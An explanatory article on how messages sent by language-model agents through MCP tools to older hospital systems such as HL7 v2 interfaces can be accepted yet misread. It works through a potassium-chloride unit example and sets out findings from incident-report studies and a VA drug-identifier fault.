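# Semantic mismatch between language-model agents and older automated systems

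## How an agent's request reaches an older system, and where its meaning can change

Semantic mismatch occurs when a computer system accepts a message as valid but interprets it differently from the system that sent it. A date, dose or product code can arrive in the right place and format, yet the receiving software acts on it wrongly. The problem is well known in hospitals, because each patient's care involves many separate programs. It has taken a new form now that language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, write and send such messages themselves.

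An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools and acting on their replies. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) uses a similar definition and counts as a tool any web page that the model operates through simulated clicks. Each request to a tool, known as a tool call, names an operation and supplies the values, or arguments, that the operation needs. The request often goes to an older system, also called a legacy system, which here means software that was in service before agents, was built for human users or fixed programs, and has rules that the agent's builders do not control.

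In a hospital the central system is the electronic health record (EHR), where staff keep patient data and place orders. It trades data with pharmacy, laboratory, radiology and billing systems, with devices such as glucose meters, and with the EHRs of other hospitals. Many of these systems still exchange orders and results in an older message format, HL7 version 2. Its publisher, the standards body HL7, reported in 2024 that 95% of US healthcare organizations were using it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial*. A message consists of lines called segments, and upright bars divide each segment into fields. Slightly shortened, the tutorial's line for a blood sodium result looks like this:

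`OBX|1|NM|2951-2^Sodium^LN||142|mmol/L|135-145`

OBX marks the line as an observation, and NM marks the value as a number. The remaining fields give the test, the value of 142, the unit (millimoles per litre) and the normal range. The code 2951-2 is a terminology code, an identifier from a shared list. It comes from LOINC, which covers laboratory tests. Other lists include SNOMED CT, which covers clinical concepts such as diagnoses, and the National Drug Code (NDC), which covers drug products in the United States.

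HL7 also publishes a newer, web-based standard called FHIR, which builds health data from typed records called resources. For instance, an Observation holds a test result and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. One release of FHIR has 143 such types (Amar, April and Abran, 2024, *Electronic Health Record and Semantic Issues Using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources*). On the agent's side, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way for agents to discover and call tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and may connect them to a database, a website or an EHR.

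### Form and meaning

Two systems can agree on the form of a message (syntactic interoperability) without agreeing on what it means (semantic interoperability). The National Academy of Medicine's *Procuring Interoperability* (2018) explains the difference with a laboratory result. In HL7 version 2, sender and receiver share a message format in which the third field of the OBX segment identifies the test. If they also agree that the field holds a LOINC code, then 806-0 means a manual count of white blood cells in spinal fluid, and the receiver can file the result correctly. Without a shared code list, the receiver could still find the code in that field but could not determine which test the laboratory ran.

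Adams, Howe and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of Patient Safety Incident Reports Associated with Electronic Health Record*, write that semantic interoperability should let a system use incoming data as confidently as its own. Older systems often fall short of this standard. Amar and colleagues write that most of them still exchange data in incompatible terminologies or as unstructured text. Somebody then has to write mappings, which are rules that convert a field, code or unit of one system into that of another. HL7 version 2 leaves much of this to local agreement, and the National Library of Medicine describes its implementations as often highly customized. A mapping that is correct in one hospital can therefore be wrong in another, even when the messages look alike.

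### The path of one request

Suppose a physician asks an agent to order potassium chloride for a patient whose blood potassium is low. The wording of the instruction is the first place where its meaning can change. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *"Give 40 of K" (You Know What I Mean, Don't You?)* (2005) examines an everyday spoken order to nurses, "Give 40 of K IV" (K is the chemical symbol for potassium). The order omits the unit, the potassium salt, the infusion rate and the fluid for dilution. An experienced nurse fills in these details from customary practice, but a model given the same words has to rely on its training and whatever information the application has provided.

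The application also puts a list of tools there. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application combines the tool lists of all connected servers into one registry, and the model generates its calls from that registry. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments and their types. A tool contract is what the description and schema state about a tool's inputs, outputs and effects. The protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. For the potassium order, the model picks the ordering tool and writes a call with a drug and a dose.

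The tool server checks the call against the schema and converts it into a form that the older system accepts. In a hospital, it may pass the call to interface software, which builds an HL7 message and routes it to the pharmacy. The tool server and the interface software both contain mappings, and both may fill in a value that the call left out. Neither normally has the physician's original sentence to compare with the result.

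The pharmacy system then stores the order and returns an acknowledgment. HL7's *Control* (2019), the chapter of the version 2 standard with the general rules for messages, allows a receiver to acknowledge an order once it has put the order in an input queue, and to process it later. The standard does not specify what the receiver must do next. It distinguishes an "accept" acknowledgment, which confirms safe storage, from an "application" acknowledgment, which can report how the processing went. An agent that takes confirmation of storage to mean the order has been completed has misread the reply. Orders can also fail to reach the pharmacy system when no agent is involved. Adams and colleagues quote an incident report in which a physician placed medication orders in the EHR, the orders never reached the pharmacy system, and the patient missed a dose.

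Both people and programs later read the record. *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions* reports that staff at outpatient pharmacies essentially transcribe each electronic prescription, selecting from products the software offers as closely related to the prescribed one. One pharmacist in *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* attributed some errors to "translating their information to our system's information". In an example from the National Academy of Medicine, the receiving system automatically orders a follow-up test when a laboratory result is flagged as abnormal, so a misread value can trigger further actions before anyone looks at it.

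A reply returns along the same path, and its meaning can also change on the way. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of failure in agent workflows, compiled from the research literature. One is "API semantic mismatch", in which an API (an interface through which programs call one another) returns a reply that is valid in structure but doesn't fit the agent's purpose. In the paper's example, a search tool for medical papers misinterpreted a date filter and returned publications from 2024 when the request was for papers from 2020. The paper also recounts a case in which a photo-upload service accepted an invalid address and returned code 200, the web's standard signal of success. The upload was a silent failure, meaning a wrong action that returns no error to the agent.

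### Five kinds of mismatch

The simplest cases involve quantities and units. Suppose a clinic sends a body weight of 150, in pounds, and the hospital's system reads it as kilograms. The patient actually weighs 68 kg, so the dose of any drug that the hospital calculates by weight will be 2.2 times what it should be.

In a mismatch of code or identity, the message refers to the wrong thing, which may closely resemble the right one. US electronic prescriptions identify a drug by an NDC code and a text description. If the code is for one strength of a tablet and the text names another, software that reads the code and a pharmacist who reads the text will select different strengths. People make the same kind of error in speech. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority received a report of a nurse who took a verbal order for "10 of K" and gave 10 mg of vitamin K.

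Systems mark absence, negation and status in different ways, so a receiver can misread them. According to Health Intersections' *Question* (2013), a field in HL7 version 2 can hold a value, be empty because the sender supplied nothing, or hold a pair of double quotation marks, which instructs the receiver to delete whatever it has on file. In JSON, the notation that MCP uses for tool calls, the same two marks denote empty text. An agent with no telephone number to report might well send empty text, and an adapter that copied the marks literally would erase the patient's number. Negation can be confused with absence, since an empty allergy list can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. If a receiver takes a draft order for an active one, a nurse may give a drug that the physician was still considering.

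Sender and receiver can also agree on every value but differ over what the operation does and how much of the record it covers. Suppose an agent wants to add a penicillin allergy to a patient's list and sends a message that contains only penicillin. In what HL7 calls snapshot mode, a group of repeating segments in the new message replaces the earlier group on the receiving system. A 2014 text from an HL7 working group describes this as "equivalent to a deletion of the prior group" followed by an addition. CareEvolution's *Snapshot Mode vs. Action Code Mode* documents this behaviour for a product in use, HIEBus, which in that mode treats any message with allergy information as the complete list. The agent's message would therefore add penicillin and remove the patient's other allergies. FHIR makes a similar distinction between two operations that can both look like "update" to a model. PUT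 replaces an entire record, while PATCH changes single elements of it, a difference that implementers discuss in FHIR Chat's *Empty Field* (2020).

Finally, the sender may have context that the receiver has no field for. For example, a physician may want potassium given only if a repeat blood test still shows a low level, but the order form has no place for a condition. Prescribers tend to put such information in a notes field, and *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* lists notes that extend the directions for use as a potential source of medication error. A program that acts only on structured fields will ignore the note. Long text can also be cut off. The HL7 standard recommends that a system mark shortened text with a special final character, but does not require it. Hospitals can also create their own extra segments, whose names begin with Z, and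 another hospital's system may have no rule for reading them.

### Potassium chloride, 40 of what?

The potassium order shows how a unit mismatch can get past every check on the way. The physician wants 40 milliequivalents (mEq). A milliequivalent measures the electric charge that dissolved ions carry, while a milligram measures mass. Each potassium ion carries one unit of charge, so one mEq of potassium chloride is one millimole. DrugCentral gives the salt's molecular mass as 74.55, so one millimole weighs 74.55 mg. Pfizer's *potassium chloride for injection concentrate, USP Description* gives nearly the same figure, with 2 mEq and 149 mg in each millilitre, or 74.5 mg per mEq.

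Suppose the hospital's ordering tool takes a drug and a numeric dose but has no argument for the unit, because its author took the unit for granted. The tool server fills in milligrams, the pharmacy system's default for most drugs.

| Stage | How the dose appears | Check at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's instruction | 40 mEq | None |
| Tool call | 40 | The schema asks for a number, and 40 is a number |
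| Tool server | 40, mg | The list of permitted units includes mg |
| HL7 version 2 order | 40 and mg, in separate fields | Both fields have content of the right type |
| Pharmacy system | 40 mg | The drug exists and the dose is below the maximum |
| Reply to the agent | Order accepted | No error to report |

The arithmetic is short:

- intended dose: 40 mEq × 74.55 mg per mEq = 2,982 mg
- recorded dose: 40 mg ÷ 74.55 mg per mEq = 0.54 mEq
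- ratio: 2,982 mg ÷ 40 mg = 74.55

The recorded dose is about 75 times too small. The message still passes every check in the table, because those checks only compare it with rules about messages. Only a comparison with the physician's instruction would reveal the error, and the tool call omitted the unit in that instruction. The Model Context Protocol specification provides for errors that a model can correct, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, but 40 is an ordinary dose figure. One of the specification's sample tools has the same weakness. It returns a temperature with the type "number" and gives the unit, Celsius, only in the accompanying description, so a Fahrenheit reading would pass validation. The protocol also recommends showing the user a call's inputs before sending it. Here the physician would see "potassium chloride, 40", which matches the drug and number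 in the instruction.

In the reverse case, the agent converts the dose to milligrams and sends 2,982, which the receiver interprets as milliequivalents. The order is now about 75 times too large, equivalent to some 75 of Pfizer's 40 mEq vials. If the pharmacy system has a maximum-dose rule, it would very likely stop this order, but it can't stop one for 40 mg. An attentive pharmacist may find so small a dose odd, but the software has no basis for rejecting it, so the underdose is probably more likely to get through.

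Underdoses can harm patients. *Flash who says potassium KCl says maximum vigilance* (2021), from France's health authority, Haute Autorité de Santé, describes a case in a follow-up care department that had run out of the prescribed potassium sachets and gave syrup instead. Staff miscalculated the conversion, and the patient's low potassium went uncorrected. The nurse had confirmed the sachet in the software while giving the syrup, so the electronic record looked correct but wrongly showed that the patient had received the sachet. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority warns that a potassium overdose, or a correct dose infused too fast, can lead to disturbed heart rhythm and death.

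Most potassium errors do less harm than that. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* examined 440 reported incidents in critical care, including near misses. The largest group, 149 incidents, involved a wrong concentration. None of those had a recorded serious consequence, though a few incidents of other types did. Potassium errors also occur in computerized systems without an agent. *Comprehensive analysis of a medication dosing error related to CPOE* (Horsky, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) examined a potassium chloride error in a hospital's computerized order entry system and found problems with the screens, usability and training.

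### What agents change

A fixed interface between two systems can contain the same fault. If an engineer writes a mapping that turns 40 mEq into 40 mg, every potassium order comes out wrong in the same way. Pharmacists have a fair chance of noticing the pattern, and one correction fixes all later orders. An agent, however, composes each request anew. Given the same instruction twice, it may convert the dose to milligrams the first time and send the number 40 unconverted the second. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence that the next request will be correct than it would be for a fixed interface.

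Marro and Torr regard this flexibility as the great advantage of agents. They say an agent can infer at runtime which field of one system corresponds to which field of another, so that a few prompts replace weeks of engineering. This would make many older systems affordable to connect for the first time. They also warn that small variations in a prompt or an interface can alter what an agent does, and that an agent may invent a mapping or omit a critical field, causing "silent data corruption".

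Agents also depend heavily on written descriptions of the systems they use. An engineer who is unsure what "dose" means in a pharmacy system can call the pharmacy, check old orders and record the answer in the mapping. An agent often has only one line of text to go on, and will usually proceed with the most likely meaning. Zhou and colleagues cite agents that sent restaurant queries to a search tool for scientific papers because its documentation was vague or misleading. A person would easily notice that mistake, but a dose of 40 interpreted in the wrong unit is much harder to detect.

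An agent keeps acting after the first mistake. In the potassium case, the laboratory reports the next morning that the patient's level is still low. The agent looks up the order, finds a dose of 40, and infers that 40 was not enough. It orders 80, which reaches the pharmacy as 80 mg and has almost no effect. If somebody then notices the unit error and corrects the open order by hand, the patient is due to receive 80 mEq, twice what the physician originally wanted. A conventional interface would have passed on the first order and stopped, but it could not have flagged 40 mg of potassium chloride as a strange dose. A model trained on medical text might do so if the tool's reply includes the unit. If the reply contains only the number 40, it matches what the agent sent and doesn't reveal the error.

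## What hospital incident reports show about connected systems

Most US healthcare systems have a reporting system in which physicians, nurses and technicians describe events that harmed a patient or nearly did. Adams and colleagues searched 1.735 million such reports for problems between electronic health records (EHRs) and the software around them. The reports dated from 2009 to 2016 and came from Pennsylvania's statewide reporting system and one large Mid-Atlantic health system. They covered every kind of event, including falls.

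Reporters had marked only 2,625 of the reports (0.15%) as involving health information technology (health IT), and the team read only those. Three coders with expertise in health IT decided which ones concerned interoperability. All three coded the same tenth of these reports, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They then divided up the rest, so most reports had only one coder. They identified 209 interoperability reports, 8% of those marked as health IT. Agreement of 0.69 is good for free-text accounts, but deciding a few dozen borderline reports differently would noticeably change a total of 209.

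The coders counted only reports that mentioned both a process in the EHR and an interaction with another system. They excluded problems between two parts of the same EHR product, network outages, ambiguous accounts, and anything the reporter explicitly attributed to human error, such as selecting the wrong patient. They assumed that staff had acted competently and that the systems were working as intended, unless the reporter said otherwise.

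| Clinical area | Reports | Of these, reached the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 60 (29%) | 42 (70%) |
| Laboratory | 55 (26%) | 33 (60%) |
| Radiology | 43 (21%) | 22 (51%) |
| Devices, such as glucose meters | 22 (11%) | 7 (32%) |
| Other, such as billing and dietary systems | 29 (14%) | 12 (41%) |
| All | 209 | 116 (56%) |

Of the 116 problems that reached a patient, 5 caused harm and 111 did not. Another 55 errors never reached a patient, either because staff caught them or by chance. The remaining 38 reports described unsafe conditions that had not yet led to an incident. The people who filed the reports assigned these categories themselves.

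Adams and colleagues also coded whether the EHR was sending or receiving data. In the medication, laboratory and radiology reports, 107 of 158 problems (68%) arose when the EHR was receiving information, and 51 (32%) when it was sending. An agent that only reads the EHR would therefore still depend on the direction with more reported problems. Most reports (130, or 62%) concerned two systems within one organization, while 37 (18%) concerned an exchange with an outside organization and 42 gave too little information to tell. The researchers found this surprising because exchange with outside organizations is generally considered harder.

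### Lost messages and altered ones

The study by Adams and colleagues would count both an order that never arrives and an order that arrives with the wrong dose as interoperability failures. In the two included reports that they print as examples, the message never got through, so no system misread it. In one, a medication order was not delivered and the patient missed a dose. In the other, a biopsy report did not pass from the laboratory's documentation tool to the patient's chart, which the reporter called a recurring problem.

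The coders recorded the area, direction, site and harm for each report, but not whether the data were missing, late or wrong. Their coding therefore cannot show how many of the 209 were semantic mismatches, though the printed examples suggest that many were not.

The true count could also be higher than 209. A nurse who noticed that the potassium order had arrived as 40 mg instead of 40 mEq would probably report a prescribing error and might not mark it as involving health IT. Even if the nurse did, the coders would have excluded the report if it blamed the physician or failed to mention a second system. A lost order is more likely to be counted, because the pharmacist has no order, the physician is sure of having sent one, and they soon suspect the connection between their systems.

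### Other incident series

Several other groups sorted incidents by type, and a few of their categories show data that were wrong rather than absent. In *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021) studied a Finnish university hospital as it introduced a new EHR. EHR-related reports rose from 82 in the six months before the change to 501 in the six months after. The team classified 427 of the later reports and attributed 96 (22.5%) to interfaces. Of those, 35 concerned transfer between different EHRs in the same organization and 39 between components of one system. Adams and colleagues had excluded faults between components of one product. Without those 39 reports, the Finnish share falls to 57 of 427 (13%), much closer to the American 8%.

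These interface figures show where the data were going but not what happened to them on the way. The clearest sign of altered data in the Finnish series is in another category, timing problems, where 21 reports concerned medication or treatment schedules that the EHR's programming logic had changed. A changed schedule is a wrong instruction in a valid form, though these cases may not have involved a second system.

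Jabin and Pan (2023), in *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, analysed 31 software incidents from a national repository and briefly described each one. Ten concerned interfaces with other software. In six of those, two patients were active at once in different parts of the system, so staff could confuse their records. The other four concerned transfers of patient information, of which two failed entirely, one was late and one was incorrect.

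Across all 31 descriptions, four concern data that arrived wrong or ended up in the wrong place:

- Part of a patient's concluding summary went out with incorrect information after two messages entered the software platform simultaneously.
- A public dental system held incorrect patient data because another region had delivered incorrect graphic codes.
- A radiotherapy machine saved a dose that did not match the one originally registered.
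- A radiology referral system could add an answer to a patient's history incorrectly when answers under two examination codes arrived moments apart.

The dental case comes closest to a semantic mismatch, although the description does not make clear whether the codes were wrong at the source or only wrong for the receiver. Jabin and Pan classed it as record migration, so a count of only their interface incidents would exclude it. None of the four cases harmed a patient, but the dental and radiology faults caused delays.

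The same group studied a broader set of incidents in *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports* (Jabin, Pan and Nilsson, 2024). They identified 120 issues with patient details in 90 incidents and attributed each to a human or a technical factor. Adding up their categories gives 46 issues of incorrect information or documents, of which they attributed 42 to people and 4 to technology. By contrast, missing or lost information or documents made up 28 of the 43 issues they attributed to technology.

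There is reason to doubt the pattern in these reports, in which software mostly loses data and people mostly get data wrong. A faulty mapping that changes a dose leaves the same record as a typing error, and a person who finds the wrong dose has little reason to suspect the mapping. The sample is also lopsided, since three respondents supplied 81 of the 98 reports the group collected. Those 98 reports may also overlap with the 31 software incidents, because both sets include a failure to display a text headed "terms of benefit".

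Two analyses of Pennsylvania's reports show how much the percentages depend on selection. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality* (Li, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) presents the results of Adams and colleagues alongside those of Howe and colleagues (2018), who attributed 102 of 557 EHR-related reports, about 18%, to interoperability. That is more than twice the share that Adams and colleagues found, although both teams used the same state's reporting system in overlapping years. The difference probably comes from how each team chose its reports and what it counted as interoperability, not from the hospitals.

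Categories also differ between studies, so an "interface problem" in one country is not quite the same thing in another. *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* (2013) used a Dutch register that received 4,161 medication incidents in a year. It started from an existing classification and added new terms where that did not fit. The Finnish team also added classes during its analysis.

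The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a separate database, MAUDE, for adverse events involving medical devices. Adams and colleagues describe their 8% as consistent with an earlier analysis of FDA reports. That analysis identified 712 problems in 436 health IT events and classed 96% of the problems as faults in the machine rather than in its use. Forty-six of the events involved harm to patients, including four deaths. In the Swedish hospitals, only 36% of issues had a technical cause. Part of the gap probably reflects who reports. Manufacturers, who must report to the FDA, see faults in their products, while hospital staff see what a colleague typed. Classing problems as machine or user problems does not show whether the data were lost or altered.

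### Notes that contradict the prescription

The evidence is better for electronic prescriptions, because researchers can examine the messages themselves instead of waiting for somebody to notice an error. A prescription combines structured fields with free text. Version 10.6 of the US prescribing standard has a structured form for directions to the patient, but these are mostly sent as free text in a 140-character field, according to *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*. Prescribers can also type further instructions in a Notes field.

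When a prescription has two places for an instruction, the two can disagree: the structured part may say one tablet a day while the free text says two. Palchuk, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, reviewed 2,914 prescriptions that contained free text. They found internal discrepancies in 16.1% of them, or about 470, all of which the prescribing software had accepted. They judged that 83.8% of the discrepancies could lead to adverse events. The 16.1% rate applies only to prescriptions with free text, but it is still far higher than the incident series would suggest.

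A larger study, *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018), examined a random sample of 1.4 million new prescriptions sent to US pharmacies during one week in November 2016. In 9,735 of them (0.7%), the prescriber had misused a free-text field to stop or change another prescription. The network carried about 4.1 million new prescriptions a day, so the same rate would mean roughly 28,500 such messages daily.

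Most of the instructions were in the Notes field, in phrases such as "This is a dose increase. Discontinue 10 mg. dose." Eight were in the field for the drug's name, including one that read "Trazodone 50 mg tablet discontinue Remeron". About 39% changed a dose or strength, another 39% replaced one treatment with another, and 18% withdrew or corrected an erroneous order. More than a third of the messages involved drugs that are especially dangerous when an error is made or are easily confused with others.

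Suppose a physician wants to replace a patient's 3 mg tablets of warfarin, a blood thinner, with 5 mg tablets, and writes "stop the 3 mg" in the notes. The pharmacy's software receives a valid prescription for 5 mg and adds it, but has no instruction it can act on to cancel the 3 mg one. Unless a person reads the note, both prescriptions stay active and the patient may take 8 mg a day.

The US standard has included a message for this purpose, CancelRx, since 2010. But supporting it was optional for both EHRs and pharmacies, and Yang and colleagues suggest that each side was waiting for the other to adopt it. Without CancelRx, a prescriber who discontinues a drug in the EHR changes only the EHR's own list, and may not know that. The instruction was lost because the software at one end or the other did not support the message, so a new standard would not have helped these patients much unless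 it was adopted.

The team's first automated search for the misplaced instructions used terms such as "DC" (discontinue) and "stop". It returned 4,579 prescriptions, of which 4,106 were false alarms. One cause was the drug name Adcirca, which contains the letters "dc". After several rounds of manual review, the team settled on 41 search terms and 52 exclusions. They did not follow the prescriptions further, so the number of instructions the pharmacies missed is unknown.

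Hospital orders have a similar weakness. In *Free Text as Part of Electronic Health Record Orders*, Kazi, Handley and colleagues (2024) analysed 329 Pennsylvania safety reports from 2021 and 2022 that mentioned special instructions or comments attached to an order. In 62 reports (18.8%), the instruction contradicted the order or other information. In 25, the intended reader had not seen it, and in 11 it was not viewable. Those 11 are the closest cases in the incident literature to an instruction that the receiving side could not display. The error reached the patient in 243 of the 329 cases (74%). These figures are shares of reported problems, and most free-text instructions presumably do what the prescriber wanted.

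Software can also change free text before sending it. Swedish prescribers use shorthand such as "1t3d" for one tablet three times daily, and EHRs have no common standard for it. *Assessment of ePrescription quality*, an observational study at three mail-order pharmacies, raises the possibility that an EHR translates the shorthand in a way the prescriber did not anticipate. The pharmacy would then receive complete, well-formed directions with the wrong meaning. The study suggests this as one reason why new electronic prescriptions led to more clarification calls than other new prescriptions. Only about one prescription in a hundred required a call to the prescriber, but pharmacists call only when something looks unclear, so this figure would not include wrong directions that looked clear.

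### What voluntary reports can establish

Incident reports can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often, because the number of messages that passed without trouble is unknown. Adams and colleagues could not tell whether medication problems were over-represented, since they did not know what share of EHR activity concerns medication. The FDA's MAUDE database has the same limit. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that underreporting makes it impossible to use MAUDE to find the prevalence of any type of event, and *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, adds that the database does not record how many procedures took place. Similarly, the five harmed patients in the American series represent 2% of the failures that somebody noticed, reported and marked as health IT, which is not a harm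 rate for interface failures in general.

Many reports involving health IT may have gone unmarked. Adams and colleagues argue that reporters rarely overlook health IT, and cite a 2014 analysis in which about 98.8% of report data was correctly coded as not related to it. But the collection is so large that if the remaining 1.2% of the unmarked reports did involve health IT, there would be about 20,800 of them, eight times as many as the team read.

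Incident reports leave out errors that nobody notices. Zwaanswijk, Verheij and colleagues (2011), in *Benefits and problems of electronic information exchange*, interviewed 17 people in Dutch healthcare, most of them clinicians. Interviewees described systems that put incoming data in the wrong part of the patient record or dropped them, and said they could not tell what was missing. One general practitioner assumed that "I see some information, but I might not see everything". A clinician in that position can be cautious but cannot report a specific error.

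When someone does report a problem, the report often omits the technical cause. The Finnish team could not classify 74 of 501 reports, mostly because they contained too little information. People also disagree about causes. In *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*, Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues (2021) asked five medical and six IT professionals to explain the same 12 hospital errors. In one, a person had pasted notes into the wrong patient's chart. The medical experts pointed to heavy patient loads, staff handovers and patients with the same name, while the IT experts pointed to a poor interface, missing notifications and a lack of training. Since clinicians write most incident reports, the reports are likely to attribute faults in a mapping to mistakes by busy people.

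The Swedish repository that Jabin and Pan used is an exception because its reports also have a field for the manufacturer's conclusion. That is probably why so many of their descriptions include a specific fault in the program code. Even so, they received no further details when they asked the data provider.

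## When a code changes meaning between systems

Incident reports rarely contain enough technical detail to trace a wrong value back to the mapping that produced it. Investigators did trace a drug-code error at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. The fullest account is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG). The office found the error while investigating a complaint about a prescription backlog in Columbus, Ohio.

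### Two health records for one patient

In October 2020 VA began replacing its own EHR, VistA, with a commercial product from Cerner, now Oracle Health. A medical center in Spokane, Washington, switched first, and four more sites followed in 2022. Another 166 medical centers kept VistA. Veterans can use any VA site, so one patient may have prescriptions in both EHRs.

VA connected the new EHR and the older VistA through a shared database, the Health Data Repository, which holds each patient's medications and allergies. Every drug in VA has its own number, the VA Unique Identifier. When a clinician prescribes a drug in the new EHR, an HL7 message carries the number to the repository. If a clinician at an older site then orders something for the same patient, VistA retrieves the numbers and checks the new order for interactions, duplicates and allergies.

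VA's technical documentation describes these identifiers as "meaningless" numbers. Code lists often use such numbers because a number that described the drug would have to change whenever the description did. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the number alone that it belongs to a different drug.

### The copied number

About 80% of VA's outpatient medications come from a mail-order service with seven automated pharmacies. When this service processed two or more prescriptions together, an error in Oracle Health's software caused different drugs to reach the repository under the same identifier. The new EHR still held the right information and patients received the right drugs, but the repository's copy was wrong.

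Suppose a patient's parcel contains warfarin, a blood thinner, and lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Both arrive in the repository under their own names but with lisinopril's number. The patient later visits a site that uses VistA.

| New order in VistA | Correct result | Result with the copied number |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that interacts with warfarin | Warning about warfarin | No warning |
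| Warfarin | Duplicate-order warning | No warning |
| Potassium, which interacts with lisinopril | Warning about lisinopril | Warnings about lisinopril and, wrongly, warfarin |

A clinician can notice the false warning about warfarin, but nothing on the screen shows that the other two warnings are missing. VA discovered the error through a false warning. On March 31, 2023, a clinician at an older site prescribed a new drug and saw a warning that it interacted with a drug the patient had received from a site with the new EHR. Staff knew that the two drugs did not interact. Later that day, VA's pharmacy data specialists and repository staff found the duplicated identifiers. Wrong numbers had been reaching the repository for 29 months, since the new EHR's first days in Spokane.

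Clinicians probably dismissed earlier false warnings. In one case from spring 2023, a nurse practitioner overrode an incorrect interaction warning with the explanation "renewal of current therapy". Staff who used the new EHR were unlikely to notice the fault because their own screens were correct. Those in Columbus filed 566 pharmacy-related safety reports in the eleven months before the discovery, yet the fault was found at an older site. An incident series like that of Adams and colleagues would, at best, have included a report of one odd warning.

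### Old records stay wrong

Oracle Health installed a patch on April 7, 2023, a week after the discovery. The patch gave new prescriptions the correct identifiers but did not change the records already in the repository. About 120,000 patients had wrong identifiers in those records, and roughly 67,000 of them had also received care and prescriptions at older sites.

VA asked Oracle Health to resend the data, then withdrew the request in November 2023. Robert Silverman, who chaired the pharmacy council that recommended the withdrawal, explained the decision at a hearing in February 2024 (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive*, 2025). Neither the new EHR nor the repository had a way to correct the old records, and Silverman estimated that building one would have taken about six months. VA prescriptions last no longer than a year, so all the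 affected ones would have expired by then. Instead, VA ran a script that marked records as inactive once they were 485 days old, which removed them from VistA's checks. The last records would leave the checks in August 2024, sixteen months after the patch.

At the same hearing, Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, said that the company had delivered ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the repository. But VA confirmed in its written reply to the inspectors, dated two weeks later, that the old records still had incorrect identifiers, so the ten files apparently corrected something else.

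Until the records expired, VA relied on clinicians at the older sites to check drug interactions by hand for any patient who had been to a new site. Many veterans take ten to twenty medications or more, and each new drug has to be compared with all of them. VA OIG found that VA's leaders had no process for confirming that frontline staff had received the instructions or were following them. In its later monitoring, VA made sure that each facility had acknowledged the notice, but like an HL7 acknowledgment of storage, this confirmed only that the message had arrived.

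### Further faults, and 250,000 patients at risk

While tracing the incorrect identifiers, staff found other faults in the same connection. Some medication and allergy data reached the repository incomplete, duplicated or incorrect. Allergy warnings could fail to appear, or appear for the wrong drug. Drugs that a clinician had discontinued in the new EHR could still look active in VistA.

The problem with discontinued drugs arose at least partly from the interface's specification. VA told the inspectors that it did not cover events after a drug was dispensed, such as its expiry or discontinuation. Software could therefore follow the specification and still leave VistA listing a drug the patient no longer took. Each message was correct, but VistA treated a prescription as still active when it received no further messages about it.

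VA could not determine whose data these faults had altered, so it classed everyone with a medication or an allergy on record at a new site as at risk. In September 2023 that meant about 190,000 patients with a medication and 126,000 with an allergy. Some 68,000 were in both groups, so the total was about 250,000. That total counts everyone exposed to the faults, and presumably far fewer had a clinically important error in their records. The figure of 120,000 refers only to the wrong identifiers.

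### What is known about harm

Neil Evans, the acting head of VA's EHR program, told the House hearing that VA had not found an instance of harm from the faulty interaction checks, but VA had not searched thoroughly. As of December 2023, a senior official at VA's health administration knew of no comprehensive plan to review the care of these patients. Such a review is difficult because a warning that never appeared leaves no record. Reviewers would have to determine which warnings each patient's clinicians should have seen, and then what happened to the patient.

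VA OIG describes one patient whose care suffered from incomplete data. The patient needed prednisone every day for life because a brain injury had left them unable to produce enough cortisol, an essential hormone. In spring 2023, the patient entered a residential treatment program at a site that used VistA. A pharmacist reviewed the patient's medications four days beforehand, but VistA did not show the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. The treatment appeared to have ended at least three months earlier, based on the entries VistA did show, so the admission orders left out prednisone.

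By the fifth day the patient was alternately withdrawn and angry, and felt faint. The patient told a nurse about the missing drug, found the active order on a mobile phone, and went by ambulance to an emergency room. After a dose of prednisone, the patient returned to the program that evening. Staff could have seen the prescription in a separate read-only viewer of records from both EHRs, but nothing in VistA indicated that they should look there. The cause was a missing record, not a wrong identifier, so the case does not contradict Evans's statement about interaction checks.

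### Testing at the receiving end

VA's integration office wrote the test plan for the interfaces, and Oracle Health carried it out. The plan focused on getting data from the new EHR into the repository. Case (2024) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that nobody verified what VistA's users saw when they retrieved the data. When a subcommittee member asked Sicilia why testing had missed the fault, he said he was not exactly sure, but added that the process relied heavily on manual checks and involved several organizations. Case recommended end-to-end testing.

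For the drug identifiers, such a test could have been quite short:

1. Prescribe two drugs for a test patient in the new EHR.
2. Process both together through the mail-order pharmacy.
3. In VistA, order a third drug that interacts with only one of them.
4. Confirm that a warning appears and that it names the right drug.
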